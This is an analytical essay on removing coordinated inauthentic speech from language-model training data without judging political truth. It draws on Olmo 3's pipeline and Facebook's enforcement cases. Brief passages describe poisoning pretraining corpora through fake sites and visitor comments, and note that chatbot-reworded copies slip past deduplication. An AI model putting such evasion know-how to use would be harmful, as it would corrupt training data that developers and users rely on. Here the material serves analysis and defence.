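# Filtering inauthentic speech from AI training data without choosing political truth

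## How training text is filtered and what makes speech inauthentic

A large language model first learns from a training corpus, a collection of text mostly from the web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is boilerplate, spam, pornography, stray code and duplicate pages, so before training, developers put it through a series of filters, which are rules or programs used to select which text to keep.

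Some web text is fake because a hidden network publishes it to pass as the speech of independent people. Developers have good reason to remove such text, but the tools that could do so can also remove what real people sincerely say. On political subjects, a developer who confuses the two ends up choosing which opinions a model learns from. The two are easy to confuse because filters have very little information to work with.

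### One page, from crawl to corpus

A retired farmer might write a post for a small local news site arguing that a planned wind farm will ruin the county's wells. A contractor who runs forty such sites under invented names for a client in the gas business could write the same post, word for word.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step the post would pass through. Most developers publish far less. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of filters meant to reduce harmful content, found that most of these filters are closed source.

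Processing starts with text extraction, in which a program keeps a web page's readable words and drops its code, menus and formatting. This step can remove clues about the author. *Reading the News* (2026), which describes a language model for Swedish journalism, lists author bylines among the peripheral text that its cleaning step deletes, along with links and advertisements. Deleting bylines makes sense for teaching a model Swedish news prose, but it removes the only line that names the writer. Readers' comments, however, usually stay in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that current pipelines judge whole documents and do not separate a site's own text from what visitors add. A filter therefore keeps or removes an honest post together with any fake comment beneath it.

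The next step is the blocklist, a list of websites whose text the developer removes regardless of content. Olmo 3's blocklist covers spam and adult sites. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a more recent model, describes one for known malicious domains. Because a blocklist uses only the web address, it is the closest of the usual steps to filtering by source. But an address doesn't identify the person behind the site, and a site can be blocked only after someone has found it out. The contractor's forty sites pass the filter until an investigator exposes them, and he can then register another.

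The next step applies simple text rules, which discard documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves, use stock spam phrases or are not in English. Together with the blocklist, these rules cut Olmo 3's pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The rules check surface features of the text and take little compute, but they don't filter out competent writing, whether or not the writer is honest.

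Then the developers remove duplicates. Olmo 3's pipeline first deletes exact copies, then near-copies (such as one article on several sites with different headers), then long passages that recur across documents. About 9.7 billion documents remain. This step is the most relevant to fake networks, since lazy operators paste one article onto forty sites. But forty newspapers that carry the same wire story leave the same pattern, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases. One copy also stays in the data. From each cluster of near-copies, Olmo 3's developers kept the page with the latest crawl date, so the farmer's original could be dropped in favor of a page that copied it. They note that a high number of copies is a weak sign of good quality, and that removing duplicates discards the count. This also discards a trace of coordination. And if a contractor has a chatbot reword the post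 forty times, all forty versions may well get through.

The last step is a classifier that scores quality. A developer collects examples of text it considers good and trains a small model to distinguish them from ordinary web text. The score measures how closely a document resembles the good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes this as the most effective of the common methods and gives Wikipedia and books as typical reference sets. Olmo 3's developers used chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit. Other pipelines have a model grade each document directly. The one in *CuraWeb* (2026) scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any document that falls short on even one of them, which cut its pool from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. None of the four scores measures who wrote the text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* adds a classifier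 for "sensitive content", which also judges only the text itself.

Quality in this sense doesn't track truth either. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. The filter gave higher scores to text that resembled professional news, and unreliable outlets write in that style too. Newer classifiers train on other examples, so the exact result may not apply to them, but newer filtering methods don't add a test of truth.

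Pages that survive filtering do not all carry equal weight in training. Olmo 3's developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. They set the proportions of the topics by training many small models on different blends and comparing test scores, a method that favored science and software. They discarded low tiers and repeated the best text up to seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original pool. None of these steps targeted a political view, but once every page has a topic label, it takes very little extra work to add a topic filter, which removes text because of its subject, regardless of who wrote it.

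### What later training adds

A model that has learned only from the corpus is a base model. It continues text and does not yet behave as an assistant. To make it one, developers train it further, first on chosen answers to imitate and then often on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. This training changes what the model says about politics, sometimes a lot.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the same 84 prompts to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after this later training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, and a prompt about abortion access with an argument that access is a right. The assistant version answered both with neutral summaries. On a partisan scale Tam built from the tweets of members of Congress, the spread of the assistant version's scores was less than a quarter of the base model's. Tam fitted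 the scale to the assistant version, so it is better for comparing the spread of scores than their partisan lean. The partisan structure remained inside the model, but later training had cut its connection to the output. Tam warns that a determined user, or a model that adapts to a user's party, could restore that connection.

The choice of example answers used in training also affects a model's political stances. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained the same base model on each of two sets of example answers. One set moved the model toward supporting immigration, while the other moved it toward neutrality. Later training on preferred answers changed these stances very little. Such effects can also be unintended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that a model's political answers changed after training only on opinions about sports teams,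 though in no clear partisan direction. The paper suggests that the model may simply have learned to voice opinions in general.

Some developers openly use training to shape how their assistants discuss politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the assistant as conservative or liberal. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company reinforces this training with instructions at the start of each conversation. It also concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

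The corpus still matters. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in the training data of three model families with the stances of the models themselves on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, and most base models already leaned the way the later versions did. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this can't show that the data caused the lean, but it suggests that later training mostly works with what the corpus supplied. But a lab with a fair corpus could still tilt its model in later training, and a critic who inspects only the corpus would miss it.

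### Who speaks, how many, and what they say

Deciding whether the wind-farm post is fake requires a definition of fake. The most useful starting point is *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) by Camille François, who worked at Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns. It splits online deception into three parts that call for different remedies. Manipulative actors knowingly run a campaign while hiding their identity and intent. Deceptive behavior covers the techniques, such as bot armies and paid engagement, that make a few people look like a large, spontaneous crowd. Harmful content is the message itself, such as a false cure, a doctored video or hate speech. Others have extended the scheme. For example, Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed distribution as a fourth part.

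Inauthentic speech is a matter of actors and behavior. It is speech whose source deceives the audience about who is speaking or how many are. Authentic speech comes from people or publishers who are who they appear to be. Neither definition mentions truth, and all four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | A school newspaper reports the score of its own team's game. | A man recommends, under his own name, a cancer cure that does not work but that he believes in. |
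| **Inauthentic** | "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone hacker but in fact a persona of Russian military intelligence, releases genuine documents stolen from the Democratic Party in 2016. | Seemingly unconnected Twitter accounts, all run by a Russian troll farm, report a chemical disaster in Louisiana in 2014 that never happened. |

People tend to forget that fake posts can make true claims and that sincere posts can make false ones. The contractor's forty sites still defraud their readers if wind farms do threaten the county's wells, and the farmer is still a real person with a mistaken opinion if they don't. Checking the claim about the wells therefore doesn't help a fact-checker determine which of them wrote the post.

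Speech can be authentic even when the speaker hides their name or takes government money. A dissident who blogs under an obvious pen name conceals who she is without posing as somebody else or as a crowd. François defends anonymity for this reason, and adds that banning it would barely slow a well-funded intelligence service. A state-controlled outlet, whose editorial line a government sets, is authentic when it publishes openly as a state outlet. The Kremlin-controlled Baltnews network was inauthentic because it looked independent.

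### Why the filter ends up reading the message

François observes that content is the most visible part of a campaign. Anyone can read a post and judge it, but tracing the actor or spotting the pattern takes data that social media companies have and outsiders rarely do. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed the rules of thirteen platforms in 2021 and found that they targeted behavior most often, followed closely by content. Rules about actors were rarer, partly because even the platform may not know who a user really is. The best-known attempt to police conduct and leave opinions alone is Facebook's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Facebook uses the term for networks that work together and rely on fake identities to mislead people.

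An AI lab has much less evidence than Facebook for identifying inauthentic speech, because it did not host the speech. It has no login records or user reports, and it cannot tell that one laptop posted to forty sites. It has only some text, a web address and the date of the crawl. So a filter that aims at actors or behavior usually has to work from content, which brings in political judgment. Suppose investigators expose the contractor's network, and a lab trains a classifier on its articles to find similar ones. The classifier will learn the network's style, but also its argument that wind farms ruin wells. The farmer makes that argument too, so his post will be scored as fake. To prevent this, somebody at the lab has to decide which features of the text are signs of the network and which are common to anyone on one side of a county dispute, and reasonable people on the two sides would decide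 differently.

Olmo 3's handling of PDF files is a small, unpolitical example of the same slide from judging a document's circumstances to judging its words. The model's developers wanted to remove private documents that contain personal information, so they sensibly asked whether each type of document was meant for the public. To answer this at scale, they had language models read the opening of each file and infer its type from the words. This works tolerably well for bank statements, which are easy to recognize from their text.

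Some methods partly avoid this problem. A lab can base a blocklist on an outside investigation of who owns a site, though it then relies on the investigators' judgment as well as their evidence. Graf and colleagues propose filtering user comments separately, marking down pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing crawls of a page over time to catch text that visitors added later. These checks use facts about a page and don't require a view on its politics. They are only proposals so far, and they are imprecise because many honest small sites let anyone comment.

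### Removing real speech and keeping fake speech

A filter for inauthentic speech can remove authentic text (a false positive) or keep inauthentic text (a false negative). A stricter filter keeps less inauthentic text but removes more authentic text, so a lab has to choose how many errors of each kind it will accept.

If fake documents are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can remove far more real documents than fake ones. Suppose that one in a thousand documents is fake, though nobody has a good count, in a pool of 9.7 billion, the size of Olmo 3's after duplicates were removed. Suppose also that a filter catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It would remove about 8.7 million fake documents and about 97 million real ones, or eleven real documents for every fake, and miss about a million fakes. To remove no more real documents than fake ones, it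 would have to flag fewer than one real document in a thousand. If the fakes cluster on a few contested subjects, many of the mistakes will too, because what sincere people write on those subjects most resembles the fakes.

Existing filters already remove real speech, and not at random. The GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gave lower scores to student newspapers from rural and less educated areas. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. It is hard to find out whose text is removed, because the filters keep no record of authors. *AboutMe* (2024) collected websites on which people describe themselves, then ran ten common filters over them to see whose pages were removed.

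The writers are unlikely to complain, because nobody tells them when their blogs are dropped from a corpus. The lab cannot easily catch the mistake either. *Reading the News* tuned its filters by examining the articles they flagged. Its main target was sports results and weather forecasts that software generates from templates, which a reader can recognize at a glance. But a reader can't tell from the text whether the farmer exists. To measure either kind of error, a lab needs a sample of documents whose authors are known from other evidence.

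## How Facebook's rule against fake networks reached real people

Since 2018 Facebook has used its records of who controls which accounts to enforce its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, which the company says it applies regardless of politics. Real people have still lost pages and accounts, at first as a side effect of Facebook removing fake ones and later because it deliberately removed real ones under a companion rule.

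### How fake accounts became the test

The rule grew out of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. When Facebook acknowledged in 2017 that Russian-linked groups had bought ads on the site, its executives said the problem was that the buyers had hidden who they were. As the law professor Sarah Haan recounts in *Bad Actors* (2020), chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg said that Facebook would have permitted most of the ads if "legitimate people" had run them. This approach let Facebook remove the ads without objecting to their content. Haan points out that US law on foreign election interference, by contrast, applies even to foreigners who are open about who they are.

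Facebook coined the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018. That July, Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy, defined it loosely in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018). In December, Gleicher (2018) published a short post and video on what the phrase meant and how it differed from "fake news". Facebook has rewritten its July definition several times, and *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy page of its parent company, Meta, includes a log of earlier wordings.

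| Version | What the network does | Role of fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Misleads others about who its members are or what they are doing | Not mentioned |
| October 2019 | Works together to mislead people about who its members are and what they are doing | Central, for domestic campaigns with no government behind them |
| Start of 2021 | Tries to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal | Central |
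| A later version | Evades detection or appears authentic, pursues strategic objectives and mainly seeks to manipulate public debate | Central |
| Current | Evades detection or appears authentic | "False identities" are central |

Facebook explained the idea behind the rule most clearly when it released the October 2019 version. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher wrote that most of the content in these campaigns "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if authentic people shared it. Facebook objected to hiding the organization behind a campaign, making it look more popular or trustworthy than it was, or dodging enforcement. But when the company found a domestic campaign built on fake accounts, it would remove "all inauthentic and authentic accounts" directly involved. For foreign or government operations, it would remove everything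 on the site connected to the people behind them.

Facebook has never defined coordination exactly. An early policy text required only "multiple" accounts, Pages (public profiles for organizations, causes or public figures) or groups "working in concert". *Hoodwinked*, an October 2020 report by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, still described the policy as "somewhat cloaked in mystery".

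The early definition of "inauthentic" was also broad, covering misleading people about an entity's identity, origin or purpose, or about how popular something was. Haan describes a group of liberals who used their real names to run a Page called "Conservative Alabama Politics", which tried to influence conservative voters. Facebook treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, though their only deception was posing as conservatives. Meta has since removed "purpose" and "popularity" from its list of forbidden deceptions.

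The rule therefore stayed narrow mainly because of the fake-account condition. In a May 2021 report, Facebook explained why it relied on that condition rather than on the posts themselves. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) relates that the company had seen covert operators copy real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unknowingly share memes that operators had made. The same post could come from either, like the wind-farm post that both the farmer and the contractor might write.

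The change from "fake accounts" to "false identities" closes a loophole that Azerbaijan's ruling party had found. In October 2020 Facebook removed 589 accounts and 7,665 Pages that it linked to the party's youth union. According to *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020), the operators mostly used authentic accounts to create Pages that looked like personal profiles, with invented names and stock photos. They commented through these Pages, so nearly every commenter was fake. The current version of the rule also drops the requirement that a network mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so Meta no longer has to judge what a campaign was trying to achieve.

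### A real protest with a fake founder

In July 2018 Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts that it judged to be one inauthentic network. One of the Pages, "Resisters", had created an event page titled "No Unite the Right 2 - DC" for a protest in Washington planned for August 10 to 12. The protest was against a rally by Jason Kessler, the main organizer of the deadly white nationalist gathering in Charlottesville the year before.

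By then the protest had real organizers. Gleicher wrote that fake administrators of Resisters had connected with the administrators of five legitimate Pages to co-host the event. These Pages posted information about transportation, materials and locations. About 2,600 users had marked themselves as interested and more than 600 said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the five administrators and began telling the users what had happened.

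Facebook's public evidence against Resisters consisted mostly of links to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm behind much of the 2016 activity. One of the agency's accounts had shared a Resisters event, and one had been an administrator of the Page for seven minutes. The operators had also used tools that conceal a user's location and paid other people to buy their ads. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, wrote in the same post that this was not enough to name the agency, because authentic political groups had also interacted with its content and somebody else could have been copying its methods. He added that enforcing the rule didn't require knowing who was responsible. He was right, because a company can show that a person is invented without learning who invented him. But outsiders had to trust Facebook's finding that the accounts were fake, and Facebook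 said it did not yet have all the facts.

The local organizers were angry. They said they had taken over the page and were using it for their own counter-protest, according to Colorlines' *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page*. One of them told reporters that turnout might suffer because people were trying to work out what was legitimate (Manila Bulletin, 2018).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took their side within days. EFF (2018) put the number of local groups involved at a reported 18 and complained that Facebook had given them no chance to show that the protest was theirs or to dispute the Russian link. It also objected to Facebook's description of the legitimate Pages as "unwittingly" helping, since there was nothing unwitting about their opposition to the rally. EFF warned that if one bad actor's involvement is enough to cancel an event, the same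 thing will keep happening. (The article at first overstated Facebook's findings about Russia, and EFF corrected it.)

EFF had a precedent for a milder remedy. In 2010 Facebook removed an Egyptian page called "We Are All Khaled Said" because its administrator used a false name. After several NGOs intervened, the company let the page back up on condition that another administrator step in. The page later called for the street protests of January 25, 2011, part of the uprising that toppled Hosni Mubarak.

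Facebook had some reason to act fast, since an unknown operator was gathering people for a street protest less than two weeks away. It was also plainly right to tell the users. But Facebook could have done both without deleting the event, because handing it to the five co-hosts would also have removed the operator. This option was fairly obvious, since Gleicher mentioned in the same announcement that groups typically stay up after the company disables their administrators.

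Meta's current policy comes close to what EFF wanted. When the operators of a fake network manage or co-opt a community of real people who took no part in the deception, Meta may remove the operators and let the community stay, but the policy doesn't require it to.

A training filter can make the same mistake with any website that has a fake owner and real contributors. The contractor's fake local news sites might well print letters from county residents, and a blocklist that excludes the sites would also exclude those letters.

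### Real teenagers with a shared script

In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that teenagers around Phoenix, some of them minors, were earning money by flooding social media with posts in support of President Trump. They worked for Rally Forge, a marketing firm, and the money came from Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA. According to a follow-up Post article carried by Anchorage Daily News (2020), the teenagers took their messages from a shared online document and changed the wording slightly to get past automated detection. They earned bonuses if their activity drew more engagement. Some of the messages falsely suggested that somebody was deliberately inflating coronavirus case counts, and others cast doubt on mail-in voting.

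The teenagers posted both under their own names and as invented people. The Daily Beast's *Turning Point Hired Arizona Teens to Flood Social Media*, summarizing the Post's first report, mentions thousands of identical posts on the teenagers' own accounts. Gleicher wrote that many of the fake accounts used stock photos and posed as right-leaning individuals from across the country, and that some had posed as left-leaning in 2018. When Facebook's automated systems caught most of the fake accounts, the operators turned to what the company calls "thinly veiled personas", which were extra accounts under slight variations of their real names.

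Turning Point Action called the work "sincere political activism" by real people who believed what they posted. That may be true of many of the teenagers, but someone who believes every word still deceives readers by posting as three different people.

The defense is stronger for posts that a teenager made once, under his own name. Readers knew who was speaking, but not that he was being paid or that his friends were posting from the same document. They could easily have mistaken the posts for spontaneous support. It is a close question whether that deceives readers about how many people are speaking. Campaigns do similar things all the time, and the researcher Shannon McGregor, whom CJR quotes, calls coordinated posting by supporters "a routine campaign practice".

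Facebook had found enough fake accounts to apply its rule, so it did not have to answer that question. In October it removed 202 accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts, including authentic accounts that belonged to the network. It also banned Rally Forge. The firm's president, Jake Hoffman, was running for the Arizona House of Representatives and lost his personal account less than a month before the election.

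Facebook let Turning Point USA keep its accounts, saying it couldn't determine how much the group's leaders knew about the fake ones. Philip Howard, director of the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that others would try the same thing if exposure had no consequences. Gleicher replied that the company had to rely on "evidence we can observe on the platform", and he asked regulators to set clearer standards for political advocacy. A test for fake accounts will usually identify the people who operate them more easily than the people who pay for them.

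The posts themselves were mostly ordinary. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* examined data that Facebook had supplied and concluded that the vast majority of the content was fairly standard political and issue advocacy. The deception lay in the fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, whose comments passed for the views of ordinary people. If an AI lab trained a classifier on everything Facebook removed in this case, the classifier would mostly learn what American conservatives and hunting enthusiasts sound like. (Rally Forge's other client in the case was a pro-hunting group.)

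### A rule for real people

The fake-account test doesn't cover real people who use their own names to organize something dangerous. Facebook saw the consequences on January 6, 2021, when supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. According to CJR, Facebook staff concluded in a leaked internal report that the emphasis on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people plotting an insurrection. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook introduces new tactic to fight 'social harm'* (2021) reported that the company realized it had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

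On September 16, 2021, Facebook announced a policy to fill the gap. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) defined "coordinated social harm" as networks of "primarily authentic users" organizing to break the site's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that a tightly organized group can do far more damage than its individual posts suggest, so Facebook should be able to act against the core of the network as well as each post.

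The first target was a network linked to Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a loose German movement against pandemic restrictions. Its supporters included opponents of vaccines and masks, conspiracy theorists and some far-right extremists. Facebook removed almost 150 accounts, Pages and groups and blocked users from sharing links to the network's websites. It did not ban all Querdenken content. Gleicher told reporters that "simply sharing a belief or affinity" with a movement would not be enough for Facebook to act (Klepper, *Facebook bans German accounts under new 'social harm' policy*).

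As evidence of harm, Facebook said that the network had repeatedly broken its rules on health misinformation, hate speech, harassment and incitement, and that Facebook had already taken action against the offending posts. It said that the network typically portrayed violence as the way to overturn the government's restrictions and, "based on public reporting", that the group had physically attacked journalists, police and medical staff. DW's *Facebook deletes accounts of German anti-lockdown group* supports part of this last claim, reporting that members of the movement attacked police officers and journalists at several protests. Klepper notes that Germany's domestic intelligence agency had put some adherents under surveillance.

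That is decent evidence that parts of the movement were violent, but much weaker evidence about the particular accounts Facebook removed. Gleicher's announcement gave no count of violations and didn't connect the owners of those accounts to any attack. An Associated Press review carried by Japan Today found that Facebook at first declined to provide examples of the removed content and eventually released four posts. One falsely stated that vaccines create new variants of the virus, and another wished death on police officers who had broken up violent protests. Similar posts were still up elsewhere on the site.

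The removal also affected the movement's opponents. Reset, a British nonprofit that had been monitoring the accounts, found that many of the deleted comments came from people trying to rebut Querdenken. Those comments presumably disappeared because they were on posts by the deleted Pages. Reset, which often criticizes social media companies, suspected that Facebook mainly wanted to impress policymakers in the days before Germany's federal election. Facebook described the action as a measured response to users who were working together to break its rules.

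Amélie Heldt, a legal scholar, gave a more mixed verdict in Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021). She observed that "coordinated social harm" did not exist as a category, in law or in Facebook's terms, until the company used it against Querdenken. German law doesn't forbid spreading conspiracy theories. But the network had also broken older rules, and she thought the small number of removals looked proportionate. The collective penalty troubled her most. By the standards that apply to a state, Facebook would have needed to show that each person had actively supported the wrongdoing.

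The new policy departs from Gleicher's 2019 statement that Facebook acted on behavior, not on who people were or what they said. Facebook mentioned that some Querdenken users had duplicate accounts, so the network involved some deception, but the definition of coordinated social harm doesn't require any. It does require violations of Facebook's content rules, one of which concerned false claims about health. To enforce that rule, somebody at Facebook had to decide which claims about the pandemic were false, a kind of decision the fake-account test had let the company avoid.

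There may be good reasons to stop organized incitement, whoever is behind it, but they have nothing to do with fakery. A lab that uses a platform's findings needs to separate those about incitement from those about fake networks. If it added the blocked Querdenken websites to a blocklist of fake networks, it would be removing authentic political speech mislabeled as fake.

### Matters of degree

A year before the Querdenken removals, the legal scholar evelyn douek argued in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020) that Facebook's original rule was less neutral than it sounded. She held that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and that nearly everything online is somewhat coordinated and somewhat inauthentic. Deciding how much is too much is therefore a value judgment, and a platform can make it differently for people it likes.

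One of douek's examples was the prank on President Trump's rally in Tulsa in June 2020. Young TikTok users reserved tickets they did not intend to use, swapped advice on how to register with fake details, and deleted their videos to hide the plan. Many people found this charming. She asked whether they would have felt the same if QAnon conspiracy theorists had done it to Joe Biden. Gleicher answered that the prank fell outside Facebook's rule because it involved no fake accounts on Facebook and did not mislead Facebook's users.

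He gave a similar answer about 14 large Facebook Pages that presented themselves as independent while driving traffic to the Daily Wire, a conservative site. The Pages published the same articles at the same time with the same text. Facebook said this did not break the rule because the accounts were real. It later admitted that the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. The New York Times had reported that Facebook took no action against the Pages because it feared looking biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputes.

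Clearly, douek is right about coordination. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, told the podcast Community Signal that one of the company's automated systems once blocked people for writing "Happy Thanksgiving" because so many were writing it at once. People who share an opinion, a holiday or a union will say similar things at similar times. Coordination alone, however extensive, doesn't prove that anything is wrong, and how much of it an election campaign should be allowed to organize depends on one's view of how politics should work.

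Authenticity has gray areas too, such as a teenager's second account under a variation of his own name. But a retired nurse from Ohio who comments on the news either exists or doesn't, whatever one thinks of her comments. The best reply to Douek is to confine the rule to clear cases like the nurse's.

Facebook can check such cases against its records. Zhang worked on a network in Honduras in which a single account ran both the official Page of the country's president and hundreds of Pages posing as people. She said this was obvious from inside the company because its systems already recorded who administered each Page. Employees could identify the network from those records without judging Honduran politics.

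Political opponents may also find it easier to agree on a test of this kind. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes a recent removal of fake accounts by X, which one commentator praised as a shift toward exposing propaganda. DiResta, a former researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, replies that the observatory and Twitter did exactly the same thing before Twitter became X. One episode doesn't prove much, but the Querdenken removals probably wouldn't have won approval so easily.

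The reply answers only part of douek's argument. Choosing a narrow test is itself a value judgment, and it benefits some operators. The owners of the Daily Wire's helper Pages misled readers about their independence but went unpunished because they used real accounts. Anyone who can afford to recruit real people can avoid the rule in the same way. Whether false identities are "central" to an operation is also a matter of degree, and Meta's policy sets no threshold.

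A company can still enforce a clear rule arbitrarily. Zhang found about three dozen suspicious networks around the world, and Facebook removed most of them under other rules. She had to push for almost a year before an investigation began under the coordinated inauthentic behavior policy. She compares the policy to the law against jaywalking, which many people break and police enforce only occasionally. Even with a neutral definition, a company treats parties unequally if it investigates one party's networks promptly and delays investigating the other's.

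Outsiders can catch this only if they see the evidence, and douek complained that the platforms hold nearly all of it. The fake-identity test at least gives outsiders something definite to examine. In the Rally Forge case, Facebook shared 196 accounts, 36 Pages and 75 Instagram accounts with the Stanford Internet Observatory (2020), which could then confirm that many of the commenters did not exist. The Associated Press got only four posts in the Querdenken case.

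On balance, the reply holds for invented people, provided that the penalty affects only them. In Washington, Facebook found fake administrators and deleted an event that also belonged to real ones. The 2019 policy has the same flaw because it extends removal to every authentic account "directly involved" without saying how much involvement is enough.

Some academics would rather drop the term "inauthenticity". Giglietto, in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an overview of his research program, reports a shared dissatisfaction with the platforms' concept and a move toward "manipulation" instead. The new concept might well cover the Daily Wire's helper Pages, which the old one missed. But somebody would have to decide which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation, and people's politics are likely to influence that judgment far more than their judgment of whether the nurse from Ohio exists.

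## The laptop story and the lab-leak claim

A test for fake identities would not have flagged the speakers in two of the best-known disputes over platform censorship. In October 2020, Twitter and Facebook suppressed a story that the New York Post, a real newspaper, had published under its own name. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, regardless of who posted them. The companies backed down both times, but they had made a different mistake in each case, and an AI lab could make either one.

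### A suspected hack

On October 14, 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published corruption allegations about Joe Biden's family, based on emails that supposedly came from a laptop his son Hunter had left at a repair shop. The files had come through Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer, and no other news outlet had verified them.

Twitter stopped users from sharing the article and locked the Post's account. It eventually cited its policy on hacked materials, which banned using the service "to distribute content obtained without authorization", according to The Week's *Twitter announces 'stunning policy reversal' after New York Post article block*. Taken literally, that ban covers a good deal of investigative journalism. But Engadget noted that Twitter had applied the rule earlier that year to links to a cache of leaked police files, so it hadn't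 invented the rule to help Biden.

Facebook took the milder step of showing the story to fewer people. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had sent the story to fact-checkers and "temporarily demoted" it while waiting for a reply (Meta, 2024).

Both companies had some reason to suspect Russia. It had leaked stolen documents through its Guccifer 2.0 persona in 2016, and before the 2020 election the FBI warned platforms to expect another "hack-and-leak" operation. Some companies then changed their rules to prohibit hacked materials, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about government pressure on platforms. Zuckerberg recalled a warning specifically about the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company that had paid Hunter Biden to sit on its board, and the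 Post's story closely matched that warning.

But the FBI already had the laptop, which nobody seriously disputes. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee (2024), who were building a case against the bureau, argue that it led the companies to believe the Post's allegations were Russian. According to National Review's account of their report, some companies asked the FBI whether this was the operation it had warned them about, and the bureau would not acknowledge that it had the laptop and had authenticated it. It may have stayed silent because it usually doesn't discuss open investigations. Still, it had given the companies a warning that pointed toward Russia without telling them about evidence against that explanation.

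According to National Review's description of Facebook's internal messages, employees first remarked that the story was just what the FBI had predicted. They then realized they had no evidence that anyone had hacked or stolen the emails, so the company instead limited the story under its misinformation policy, even though it didn't know whether the story was true.

Twitter soon retreated. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, first called it "unacceptable" to have blocked the link without giving context. Late on October 15, the company's policy chief, Vijaya Gadde, announced that Twitter would remove hacked material only when the hackers or "those acting in concert with them" shared it directly (Wagner, 2020, *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm*). It would label other posts containing hacked material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) quoted her concern that the old rule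 could have unintended consequences for journalists and whistleblowers.

A Twitter spokesman said the Post's article would stay blocked despite the rule change (BNN Bloomberg, *Twitter Revises Hacked Documents Policy After N.Y. Post Dispute*), but the company let users share it the next day. Twitter had abandoned the rule in under two days, but it kept the Post locked out of its account for more than two weeks. It restored access on October 30, after senators had accused it of censorship at a hearing (DW, *Twitter backs down in NY Post Hunter Biden row*, 2020).

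The suspicion turned out to be wrong. Zuckerberg conceded in his letter that the reporting "was not Russian disinformation", and federal prosecutors used data from the laptop at Hunter Biden's gun trial in 2024. However, two experts who examined a copy of the drive for The Washington Post in 2022 authenticated about 22,000 emails but could not verify most of the data. Genuine emails also don't prove the New York Post's allegations about Joe Biden. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) point out that the Republican effort to impeach him found no evidence of wrongdoing.

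The public letter that people often blame for the suppression can't explain the platforms' decision, because it appeared on October 19, five days after they acted. In it, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story looked like a Russian operation, while admitting that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. *The Intelligence Community 51* (2024), a report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees, accuses the signatories of coordinating with the Biden campaign.

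Many people also believe that the suppression decided the election. The House report on the FBI cites a poll by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, which concluded that 9.4 percent of Biden voters would have abandoned him if they had been fully aware of the scandal. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what they would have done and the poll doesn't show how many of those voters missed the story because of Twitter or Facebook.

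Even if Russian hackers had stolen the emails, the Post's article would have been authentic speech, because readers knew the Post was speaking. A hidden source might have deceived the newspaper about where the files came from. Readers deserve to know about that risk, and a label can disclose it. Twitter's revised rule made nearly the same distinction between hidden and open speakers. It still allowed Twitter to remove a persona like Guccifer 2.0, but it didn't apply to reporters who wrote about what the persona had released.

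### A claim that Facebook called debunked

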